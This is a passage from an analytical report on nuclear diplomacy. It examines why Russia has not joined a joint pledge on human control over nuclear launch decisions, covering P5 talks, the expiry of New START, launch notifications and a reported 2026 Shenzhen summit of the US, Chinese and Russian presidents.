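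Before that conference, Ryabkov predicted that any final document would have to rest on the lowest common denominator. Human control looks like a good candidate, since all five nuclear-weapon states had affirmed it in some form. The conference agreed on no document, so nobody can tell whether Russia would have accepted a sentence on human control. But a document that needs the consent of nearly every country in the world is a poor way to get a pledge from the five nuclear-weapon states.

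### The channel that stayed open

The P5 process survived the invasion. The table shows who has chaired it since and which meetings are on the public record.

| Chair | Known meetings | Subjects mentioned publicly |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022–23 | Cairo, June 2023 | Nuclear posture and risk reduction |
| Russia, 2023–24 | Riyadh, February 2024; Geneva, July 2024 | None in the Russian press releases |
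| China, 2024–25 | Dubai, December 2024 | Nuclear doctrines |
| United Kingdom, from September 2025 | Two meetings by December 2025 | Doctrines, perceptions of risk, practical steps to reduce it |
| France, 2026 | New York, week of 5 October 2026 | Not disclosed |

Most of the later entries come from the NPT Briefing Book's *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026). The most recent comes from the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), whose report of the New York meeting relies on diplomats who asked not to be named. France's foreign minister had said in April that in the coming year the five should discuss strategic risks, a halt to producing fissile material for weapons, the nuclear test ban and talks on strategic stability, a list that did not include AI.

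AI seems never to have been a formal item on the P5's agenda. In March 2025 Countryman listed it among the subjects the P5 should take up, and suggested extending the Biden–Xi principle to all five. In April 2026 Sahil Shah, writing for the European Leadership Network, complained that the five still had no structured discussion of how AI was changing relations between them. Officials may have mentioned it under risk reduction, a heading broad enough to include it.

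Before the war, under-secretaries and deputy foreign ministers attended the meetings. According to Countryman, the officials attending since then have been two bureaucratic levels lower, though some participants found the discussion more substantive as a result. Officials of that rank can explain a doctrine but probably lack the authority to commit a president to anything new.

The limits on the P5 talks were partly a Western decision. The Western members broadly followed a policy of "no business as usual" with Russia, and Shah writes that this made Britain cautious about widening the agenda or inviting more senior people. Countryman attributes the resistance to leaders in Moscow as well as London, Paris and Washington. Because the P5 works by consensus, any member could have kept AI off the agenda, but none is known to have tried to add it. The United States had an obvious opportunity to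 do so when it held the chair soon after signing the 2022 promise.

Low-level officials have drafted joint P5 texts before, including on definitions. In 2011 the five created a working group on a glossary of nuclear terms, led by China. In 2013, when Russia was chair, they reaffirmed their aim of presenting the glossary to the 2015 Review Conference. Russia now complains that states have no common understanding of "human control", a problem the P5 could address through similar work if its members wanted to.

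Russians also discussed the subject unofficially. The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy have brought together experts from the five countries since 2021. Their meeting in December 2023 included a session on AI in nuclear command, and they discussed it again online in June 2024, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024). Human control came first among the principles proposed at a further meeting in December 2024, and it applied to "all nuclear decisions", including the assessment of what AI systems report. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) records that the organisers also consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors. So the idea had very likely reached Russian diplomats, even if no government had formally proposed it.

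The best argument that Russia stayed out for lack of a channel to Washington is that Biden and Putin never met after the invasion. The Lima sentence came out of a meeting between two leaders, who could agree on it without months of negotiation. The American and Russian governments did discuss nuclear danger at lower levels. For example, the CIA's director, William Burns, met Russia's foreign intelligence chief in Ankara in November 2022, but Burns was there to warn Russia against using nuclear weapons, so a joint statement was unlikely.

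From 2025, the lack of a channel to Washington no longer explains Russia's absence from the pledge. Donald Trump returned to office that year, resumed direct contact with Moscow and met Putin in Alaska in August. Biden and Xi had used a similar meeting in Lima to affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Alaska meeting produced no such statement. Perhaps neither side thought of it, since they were mainly discussing how to end the war.

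### Russia's case for linkage

Russian officials have a general argument against treating nuclear risk as a separate problem. They say the danger comes mainly from political conflict between nuclear powers, and that the West created this conflict by expanding NATO and seeking military superiority. In their view, procedures and declarations don't remove the cause. Speaking about relations between the nuclear powers, Belousov told the Review Conference on 5 May 2026 that unless states remove the root causes, "none of the models for reducing nuclear danger can be viable".

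Russia has also made a harsher version of this argument, in which separate measures are unfair as well. On 25 July 2024, two days after Russia chaired a P5 meeting in Geneva, the deputy head of its delegation at an NPT meeting there accused Washington of imposing "strategic risk reduction schemes" that helped only the United States. In the same statement, which the Russian Foreign Ministry published, the diplomat called strategic dialogue with the West "pointless" until the United States and NATO dropped their hostile policy.

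The reasoning behind "unfair" is probably that the West is stronger than Russia in conventional forces, and fear of nuclear war is one of the few things that restrain it. On this view, measures that make accidental nuclear war less likely would leave the West freer to press its advantage, for instance by sending more weapons to Ukraine. Russian officials don't put it quite so bluntly, but the argument is coherent. Arms controllers would answer that an accidental nuclear war would hurt Russia as much as anyone.

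Russia also argues that the West has broken the last joint text on nuclear risk, the statement of January 2022. Belousov said that Russia had initiated the statement and that the three Western powers were moving away from it by risking a direct military confrontation. Russia reads the statement as obliging its signatories to respect each other's security interests. A Russian diplomat who believes the West broke that obligation would see little point in signing another statement with the same governments. The West could also accuse Russia of breaking the statement, because Russia invaded Ukraine less than eight weeks after signing it.

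The demands themselves are easiest to find in a speech of 16 April 2026, published as Ryabkov (2026), in *Is There a Future for Arms Control*. They concern:

- NATO's expansion towards Russia and its "nuclear sharing", under which the United States keeps nuclear bombs in Europe for allied aircraft to deliver
- American missile defence, above all the planned "Golden Dome" system, and the deployment of ground-launched intermediate-range missiles near Russia
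- British and French nuclear forces, which Russia wants any multilateral negotiation to include
- the West's overall military power, which Russia says outweighs that of any other group of states.

Russia applied the same thinking to risk reduction in its report to the 2026 conference. According to Strategic Simplicity's summary, Russia argued that such measures are inseparable from the security environment and cannot currently achieve anything. It also made clear that it will not pursue them through the group of five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT. This is awkward because Russia had told the General Assembly a few months earlier that nuclear-armed states were the right ones to discuss AI in nuclear command.

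Russia's demands about British and French forces are no obstacle to a P5 pledge on human control, because both countries have already made that promise and the pledge would bind all five states equally, which is what Russia asks for in other negotiations. Its demands about NATO's expansion have no obvious bearing on whether a person or a machine decides to launch.

Missile defence and intermediate-range missiles would give Russia a reason to automate more of its response. Missiles based closer to Russia would leave its leaders less time to decide, and a good missile defence could stop much of the Russian force that survived a first strike. If Russian planners think this way, they might want limits on American weapons before promising anything about their own command system. However, no Russian official has made this argument about the pledge, and Russia's claim that human judgment is an "absolute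 constant" is evidence against it.

### Replies to American offers of separate talks

The United States has tried to separate nuclear questions from the war. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan told the Arms Control Association that Washington was ready to discuss nuclear limits with Russia without preconditions. He also suggested that the P5 agree to notify one another of missile launches. He listed keeping a human in the loop only among the steps that might follow, so Russia had no specific proposal on human control to answer. Paul Dean made a more direct appeal eleven months later.

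Washington followed up in September with its diplomatic note on limits after New START, and Russia turned the proposal down in December. In January 2024 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, publicly explained the refusal. He did not rule out future talks, but said that the West would first have to abandon its policy of undermining Russia's security. This is the clearest example of linkage, but it concerned negotiations on strategic weapons, and Lavrov is not known to have mentioned human control.

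By 2026 the American offer had changed, and the Trump administration wanted multilateral talks that included China. Ryabkov objected that Washington meant to hold them "from a position of strength" and "solely on nuclear weapons", while avoiding the question of Britain and France. In his view, the proposals were largely declaratory and served as "additional pretexts" for seeking superiority. According to the PIR Center, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich noticed that a Western statement at the Review Conference proposed talks on strategic stability and risk reduction without using the term "arms control".

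These replies show that Russia objects to negotiations that cover nuclear weapons but leave out missile defence, conventional forces and America's allies. A one-sentence pledge is different because it would not reduce anyone's arsenal or require Russia to reveal anything. Even if Russia's objections are sincere, it is unclear why they should apply to such a pledge.

### How New START ended

New START was the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. It entered into force on 5 February 2011, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Bilateral Measures* (2026). In 2021 the two governments extended it by five years, the longest extension it allowed.

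- In November 2022 Russia postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission in Cairo shortly before it was to begin. The two sides had hoped to restart inspections, which had stopped during the pandemic.
- On 21 February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation. He complained about Western support for Ukraine and said that any return would have to take British and French weapons into account. Russia said that it would nevertheless keep to the numerical limits.
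- On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump said that it sounded like a good idea.
- By November, when the PIR Center published Ryabkov's conversation with students, Washington had given no formal answer, and Ryabkov reported no progress.
- On 5 February 2026 the treaty expired with nothing to replace it. Russia said that it would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

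Linkage explains the suspension well but the 2025 offer poorly. Ryabkov told the students that Russia would keep the limits if the United States did not upset the strategic balance, including by developing its defensive systems. He attached no condition about Ukraine. In the same conversation, he said that negotiations on strategic stability were not "conceivable" until the necessary preconditions existed. So Russia was prepared to take a significant nuclear step with the United States before its preconditions for negotiations were met.

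Ryabkov later said Russia had made its proposals because they "could help buy time" and help create the conditions for further steps. This is almost the reverse of the linkage argument, because a small measure comes first and improves the political climate. The same argument could have supported a joint sentence on human control.

Russia may have treated New START's limits differently from a pledge on human control because the limits were useful to it. They would have held back an American build-up that Russia would have struggled to match while paying for a war. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so Russia would have gained nothing comparable by joining that pledge.

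### The measures that Russia kept

Russia kept or accepted several other risk-reduction measures during the war.

| Measure | What Russia did after February 2022 |
|---|---|
| Advance notice of long-range missile launches, under a 1988 agreement | Kept it |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, which pass notifications between Moscow and Washington | Kept them running |
| A telephone line between the two militaries to avoid incidents around Ukraine | Accepted it in March 2022 |
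| Agreements not to aim missiles at one another in peacetime | Listed them in 2026 among measures it will continue |
| New START's numerical limits | Kept them and offered to prolong them |
| New START's inspections and data exchanges | Stopped them |
| Additional measures among the P5 | Resisted agreeing to them |

The launch notifications had a serious test on 21 November 2024, five days after Biden and Xi made their statement in Lima, when Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile was built to carry nuclear warheads, and American officers watching the launch could not have known what was on board. The Kremlin said Russia had no obligation to give notice of a missile of that range but had sent the United States an automatic warning half an hour before the launch. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received a brief warning through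 nuclear risk-reduction channels.

In this case, Russia voluntarily acted to prevent a nuclear misunderstanding with the government that was arming Ukraine, even while attacking Ukraine. Whatever Russian diplomats say about root causes, the armed forces evidently don't think these must be resolved before nuclear risks can be reduced. The two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres have "never once" lost contact since they opened in the 1980s, according to Shah's commentary for the European Leadership Network.

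The Russian delegation acknowledged the exceptions in its July 2024 statement. It said that because the conditions for dialogue were missing, Russia was continuing to take "a number of relevant measures" to reduce nuclear danger, and it gave the New START limits as an example. On this view, Russia may act on its own and maintain existing arrangements, but it will not negotiate anything new with the West.

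Most of the evidence fits this distinction between old and new measures. Sokov, in his European Leadership Network commentary, finds that Russia strongly supports communication links and existing measures such as launch notifications but "offers little beyond that". Shah reports that Russia, and China to a lesser extent, resisted additional measures in the P5, though both had recently become willing to discuss specific tools. A joint pledge on human control would be new, whereas Russia made the statement in its own report unilaterally.

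The telephone line of March 2022 doesn't fit, because Russia agreed to it with the United States after the invasion. Neither does the New START offer, which would have been a new arrangement. Like the launch notifications, both protect Russia directly. A warning before a launch makes the United States less likely to mistake it for an attack and respond. The telephone line helps stop a stray aircraft or missile from starting a wider war.

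A pledge on human control would have done much less for Russia's immediate safety. The United States had already made one, so Russia had whatever reassurance it offered without making a pledge in return. Joining would mainly have signaled goodwill, and the West would probably have presented it as a diplomatic success. Moscow had little wish to offer such a signal during the war.

### A price that nobody has named

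Linkage can mean bargaining, in which a state withholds something the other side wants until it gets something in return. It can also mean that relations are too bad for friendly gestures. Lavrov's reply on New START talks was close to bargaining, but there is no evidence of bargaining over human control. No Russian official is known to have said that Russia would join a pledge if the West stopped arming Ukraine, limited missile defence or did anything else. If Russia had wanted to trade its signature for something, it would have had to tell someone, although it could have done so privately.

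The analysts Countryman, Shah and Sokov all describe how the war damaged work among the P5, but none of them says that Russia is holding back on human control in particular. The closest official remark is the Russian delegate's request in October 2025 to make AI part of wider talks on strategic stability, which doesn't amount to a demand for anything in return.

The timing in November 2026 also counts against a strict rule. On 11 November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post report that Russia was discussing a mutual commitment with China and the United States to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Nine days later, after the three presidents had met in Shenzhen, the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti reported Ryabkov as saying that the preconditions for formal nuclear disarmament talks were still absent, both with Washington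 alone and with China included. According to Lenta.ru, a Russian news site, he was commenting on the results of that meeting. If the earlier report was right, Russia was willing to discuss AI in nuclear forces while maintaining that its conditions for disarmament talks had not been met, and Moscow may treat the two as separate questions.

Bad relations with the West are a more plausible explanation than bargaining, but harder to test. If this explanation is right, Russia would avoid new joint texts with the West when relations are hostile and become more open to them when relations improve. That fits the years from 2022 to 2024 and the signs of movement under Trump. But it doesn't explain why Russia made no joint statement with China, despite excellent relations throughout.

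### Are the conditions a pretext?

Many Western officials and analysts think Russia's conditions are an excuse. The newsletter Strategic Simplicity argues that Russia blames the United States for the collapse of arms control to hide its own refusal to negotiate. It emphasizes the "emptiness" of the New START offer, since Russia had stopped allowing inspections and would not discuss a new treaty. Davis argues more broadly that Putin often signals a commitment to strategic stability but does not follow through.

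The conditions are also vague. Belousov told the conference on 29 April 2026 that dialogue required "appropriate conditions", but did not say what would satisfy them. Strategic Simplicity raises the possibility that they include abandoning Ukraine. A government that asks for respect for its "core interests" and defines them itself can always say that the other side has fallen short.

Some of the criticism comes from outside the West. In a paper for the conference, the New Agenda Coalition rejected the argument that disarmament must wait for undefined improvements in security, and the Non-Aligned Movement rejected such preconditions too. This disagreement is uncomfortable for Russia, which usually seeks the support of Non-Aligned countries and presents itself as their ally against Western pressure.

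Russia can reasonably answer that NPT texts linked disarmament to security before the war. Belousov pointed out that earlier conferences had agreed by consensus that disarmament steps should promote stability and "increased and undiminished security for all", and the 2010 action plan does contain such language. But the same part of the plan also calls on the nuclear-weapon states to reduce the risk of accidental use, and it doesn't require them to settle their political conflicts first. Human control has more to do with preventing accidents than with cutting arsenals, so the text supports Russia's position on disarmament better than its position on risk.

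Russia also argues that it made serious offers and the United States ignored them. This argument has some merit. Washington never accepted the New START proposal. American officials had reasons to decline, including the growth of China's arsenal, which the treaty did not cover. But accepting the proposal for a year would have required the United States to give up fairly little and left it free to respond if Russia cheated, and it is difficult to prove that an offer was insincere without accepting it.

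Russia has cited its conditions in turning down talks on New START's successor and new measures within the P5. The charge that these conditions are a pretext would apply to human control only if Russia had also cited them in refusing a pledge on it. No government is known to have given Russia a draft pledge before the talks reported in November 2026.

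## Did the 2026 talks with the United States and China bring Russia closer to a joint pledge?

The talks brought Russia a little closer to a joint pledge, because it agreed to talk with the two governments that affirmed human control together in Lima. It has not agreed to any wording, however. In November 2026 a newspaper reported that Russia was discussing AI in nuclear arsenals with the United States and China. Eight days later Putin, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint declaration mentions neither AI nor human control.

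### What the newspaper reported

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published its story on 11 November, citing unnamed sources. According to InoSMI's *Исторический договор* (2026), a Russian translation of the article, officials from the three countries had spent several weeks trying to agree on an agenda for their leaders. They had mostly set aside the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons to look for subjects on which all three might agree. Working groups had discussed AI in the most important weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. The sources said that a commitment to control AI in nuclear arsenals might result, but they did not say that anyone had drafted one.

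One source described AI in nuclear command as a safe and fairly familiar subject that would be easy to agree on. Other subjects were harder. The United States wanted to discuss arms control, which China has long resisted, and China suggested talking about nuclear transparency instead of holding full negotiations on strategic stability.

A commitment to restrict AI could be narrower than a promise of human control. Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, the backup launch system, around sensors and fixed conditions, without anything most people would now call AI. If the three governments promised only that AI would never launch a nuclear weapon, Russia could arguably keep an automatic mode that follows fixed rules. The Lima sentence applies to any machine, however simple. Russia might therefore find a promise about AI easier to make if the drafters defined AI narrowly or not at all. Heather Williams,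 a nuclear specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the newspaper that some understanding on human control was also possible.

No government is known to have confirmed the story. Earlier that week, before it appeared, the Kremlin spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the three governments were exchanging views on the agenda for a possible meeting, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026). This supports the claim that preparatory talks were under way, but the quoted remark does not mention AI. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, relayed the newspaper's claims without adding confirmation or denial from Moscow.

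The newspaper had made a similar prediction in November 2023, when it reported, again from unnamed sources, that Biden and Xi were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weaponry such as drones, as Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) recounts. The two presidents agreed to hold talks on AI instead. The newspaper now says an agreement on human control of nuclear weapons failed at the last moment in 2023. Biden and Xi affirmed the principle in Lima a year later, but no ban on AI in drones followed. The newspaper's 2023 sources may therefore have been partly right about the subject but wrong about the timing.

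The 2026 article also describes Russia as warier than China of formal limits on AI in nuclear command. It says Moscow joins general discussions of the risks but refuses commitments that would restrict its armed forces, which fits Russia's behaviour at the United Nations. But the article goes too far in saying that Russia does not openly support the American and Chinese position that humans must decide on nuclear use. Russia had affirmed human involvement that spring in its report to the NPT conference, though it did so alone.

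### The text of the Shenzhen declaration

The three presidents met on 19 November on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The Kremlin and the Chinese state news agency released their declaration, while Trump flew home without commenting, according to AsiaOne's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026).

Xinhua's English text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four short points. The first supports reform of the United Nations, the second concerns fuel supplies, and the third warns the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. Only the fourth is about nuclear weapons. In it, the presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and add that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of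 nuclear weapons.

The declaration does not mention AI, human control or nuclear command. In one respect it is weaker than the P5 statement of January 2022, because it repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought but leaves out the part about preventing unauthorised or unintended use.

*Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), a scathing Newsweek analysis, pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on the same sentence 41 years earlier. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026), a Reuters report, quoted Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who welcomed the reaffirmation but asked for "action on disarmament diplomacy". Putin conceded that the declaration did not set ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

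The promise of a dialogue is new, and a little surprising coming from Russia. In its report to the NPT conference, Russia had argued that risk-reduction measures could achieve nothing in the current security environment. It had also insisted that any multilateral nuclear negotiation include Britain and France. Yet Putin agreed to discuss nuclear risks with the United States and China, without Britain or France, while the war in Ukraine continued.

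He may simply have seen no harm in promising to talk. Or Russia may treat discussions of risk differently from negotiations on weapons. That would fit Ryabkov's comment, reported the next day, that the preconditions for formal disarmament talks were still missing. A pledge on human control would then belong with the discussions of risk, because it limits no one's arsenal.

### The separate agreement between Trump and Xi

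Trump also met Xi and Putin separately before the three-way meeting. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, 2026). In its account, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but that phrase covers AI in general.

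| Text or account | Form | Subject | Human role | Includes Russia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | Separate accounts from both governments | Decision to use nuclear weapons | "Human control" | No |
| Commitment reported on 11 November 2026 | Newspaper report from unnamed sources | AI in nuclear arsenals | Human control a possible outcome, according to Williams | It would have |
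| Shenzhen declaration, 19 November 2026 | Published joint text | Nuclear war, nuclear risks and proliferation | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Trump and Xi, as described by Bessent | Television interview | Military decisions that use AI | Humans "involved" | No |

Bessent's version covers all military decisions that use AI, while the Lima sentence covers only nuclear ones. Unlike the Lima sentence, though, it would not cover a nuclear system that launches automatically without AI. Bessent's word "involved" is also weaker than "control" in the Lima sentence.

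Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI probably wasn't meant literally. Warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a crew may not have time to react, and neither government is likely to have agreed in a conversation to give them up. In the TechRadar article *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the agreement as covering "major" military AI decisions, which is more plausible. Udinmwen adds that neither side has explained how it would work.

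Even so, an American official described an agreement on human involvement after Trump met Xi, and nothing similar has emerged from Trump's meeting with Putin or his meeting with both leaders. Biden's meeting with Xi in Lima in 2024 also produced such an agreement, while Trump's meeting with Putin in Alaska in 2025 did not.

### What Putin and Peskov said

Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, quotes Putin as telling reporters on 19 November that AI offers various opportunities and creates various threats, and that the three leaders had discussed this at their meeting. He doesn't name the threats or mention nuclear weapons in the quotation, so they could have been discussing anything from cyberattacks to unemployment.

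When a reporter asked Putin at the start of the press conference what the leaders had discussed, he named UN reform, security "in the broadest sense", the spread of nuclear weapons, freedom of navigation and the International Criminal Court, but not AI. He added that there had been several other subjects. Zavtra (2026), a Russian newspaper, published this part of the transcript. Putin said he had most enjoyed the unexpected free discussion that followed the prepared speeches. The leaders may have discussed AI then, possibly without a text prepared by their officials.

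In another answer, when a journalist asked whether the United States could be trusted to keep agreements, Putin replied that some agreements, even if nobody carries them out fully, are better than none. That reasoning would favor even an imperfect statement on human control. A year earlier, however, a Russian delegate had told the General Assembly's First Committee that declarations on AI in nuclear command would be speculative until governments agreed on basic terms. Putin was talking about relations with Washington in general, and there is no sign that he had a statement on human control in mind.

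His other comments on AI were also general. RT (2026), a Russian state broadcaster, reported that he said on 19 November that AI had to develop without creating threats to security. The newspaper Argumenty i Fakty (2026) reported his claim that Russia has a global advantage in AI. A week later he said that AI could become an even more powerful tool in human hands, for creating things or for doing harm, including in the military field, according to RIA Novosti (2026), a state news agency. In that remark he described AI as something people use, which is in line with Russia's argument at the United Nations that people always remain responsible, but he didn't say that a person must approve a nuclear launch.

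Before the summit, Peskov had spoken about disarmament. On 28 September he said that arms control talks between Russia and the United States "were long overdue", according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). Kommersant (2026) reported that on 21 October he told Russian state television that Washington wanted to discuss nuclear disarmament, that China was not inclined to, and that Russia was ready for either. Moscow could use this position to appear cooperative to Trump without putting pressure on Xi, and China's reluctance made it unlikely that anyone would test the offer.

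### Why no commitment on AI appeared

No participant has publicly explained why the declaration leaves out AI. The simplest explanation is that Russia blocked any mention of it, and some evidence supports this. The South China Morning Post described Russia as the more cautious of the two, and Russia had told the United Nations that any declaration in this field was premature. Trump and Xi had apparently agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement, so it might seem that Putin was the one who withheld support.

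Trump and Xi did not put their understanding on military decisions in writing, even though Russia had no say over their bilateral statements. If two governments that had already agreed on the Lima sentence only discussed the subject this time, a three-way text could easily have omitted it without a Russian veto. No source has reported that Russia objected to any sentence at the summit.

Of the main ideas in the newspaper's story, the declaration included only the statement against nuclear war, which all three governments had already endorsed in 2022. It left out both a discussion of nuclear transparency, which China had suggested, and advance notice of missile launches, which Williams had considered the easiest practical result. China had drawn criticism in July for testing a submarine-launched missile without warning other countries. Russia already notifies the United States of its long-range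 launches, so it is unlikely to have been the main obstacle to an agreement on advance notice.

This suggests that the drafters dropped nearly everything specific about nuclear weapons, not just AI. China's reluctance to discuss its nuclear forces, which both Peskov and Reuters described, is a plausible reason. It explains the lack of arms control commitments better than the lack of a sentence on AI, because Xi had already accepted human control in Lima. The newspaper's source also said that Beijing saw success in nuclear talks as a way to stabilise relations with Washington.

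The United States may have had other priorities, though this is speculative. Trump wanted to talk about giving up nuclear weapons altogether, and told Xi and Putin at the start of their meeting that this was "not an easy thing to do". A sentence about human control may have seemed minor to a president who hoped for disarmament. His administration had also opposed UN resolutions on military AI partly because it feared global governance, and the newspaper's sources described the possible commitment as part of a broader programme of global governance. But the same administration had renewed the American promise of human control in May, so it evidently had no objection to the principle.

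Lack of time is a weaker explanation. On 11 November, Russian reports, including Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026), still described the meeting as only a possibility. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, was still raising it with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, shortly before the summit, according to The Star's *Rubio raises US-China-Russia trilateral in phone call with Wang* (2026). Eight days was too short to negotiate a new agreement on nuclear command, but long enough to copy a sentence that two of the three governments had accepted two years earlier. The leaders also had time to include a point about petroleum products.

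The newspaper's sources may also have exaggerated how far the talks had gone. They correctly predicted a statement against nuclear war, which makes it more likely that they knew something about the preparations. But Williams suggested the same statement without claiming inside knowledge, so it wasn't a difficult guess. It is quite possible that officials discussed AI in nuclear command, found no disagreement worth reporting, and never wrote a draft.

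The best-supported of these explanations is that the three governments settled for a symbolic text with almost nothing specific on nuclear weapons. Russia may have objected, which would be in character, but so far that is an inference from its statements elsewhere.

### The promised dialogue

The declaration does not specify a start date, participants or agenda for the dialogue on nuclear risks. Renshaw and Hunnicutt also found no time frame. Officials may have settled some of this since, but no date or format is known, and there is no public sign that AI is on the agenda.

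"Reducing nuclear risks" is broad enough to include AI, and the preparatory talks may already have discussed AI. The format would also address most of Russia's usual complaints, because Russia would take part and could refuse any text, no Western group would have drafted the wording in advance, and all the participants would have nuclear weapons. Britain and France would be absent, so negotiators would be more likely to start from the Lima sentence than from the longer Western promise of 2022.

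The 2023 summit between Biden and Xi is a mildly encouraging precedent. It also ended with a promise of talks instead of the pledge that the newspaper had predicted, and the two leaders affirmed human control a year later. However, that required both governments to agree, and Russia and the United States have a worse record. Their 2021 strategic stability dialogue lasted only until Russia invaded Ukraine.

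The three presidents may have another chance to discuss the subject. Trump is due to host the Group of 20 summit in Florida in December, where Reuters expects him to meet Xi again. Putin said he would consider going, depending on the situation in Russia. He said in Shenzhen that only God knew what would follow the three-way meeting, but that he hoped the talks would continue.
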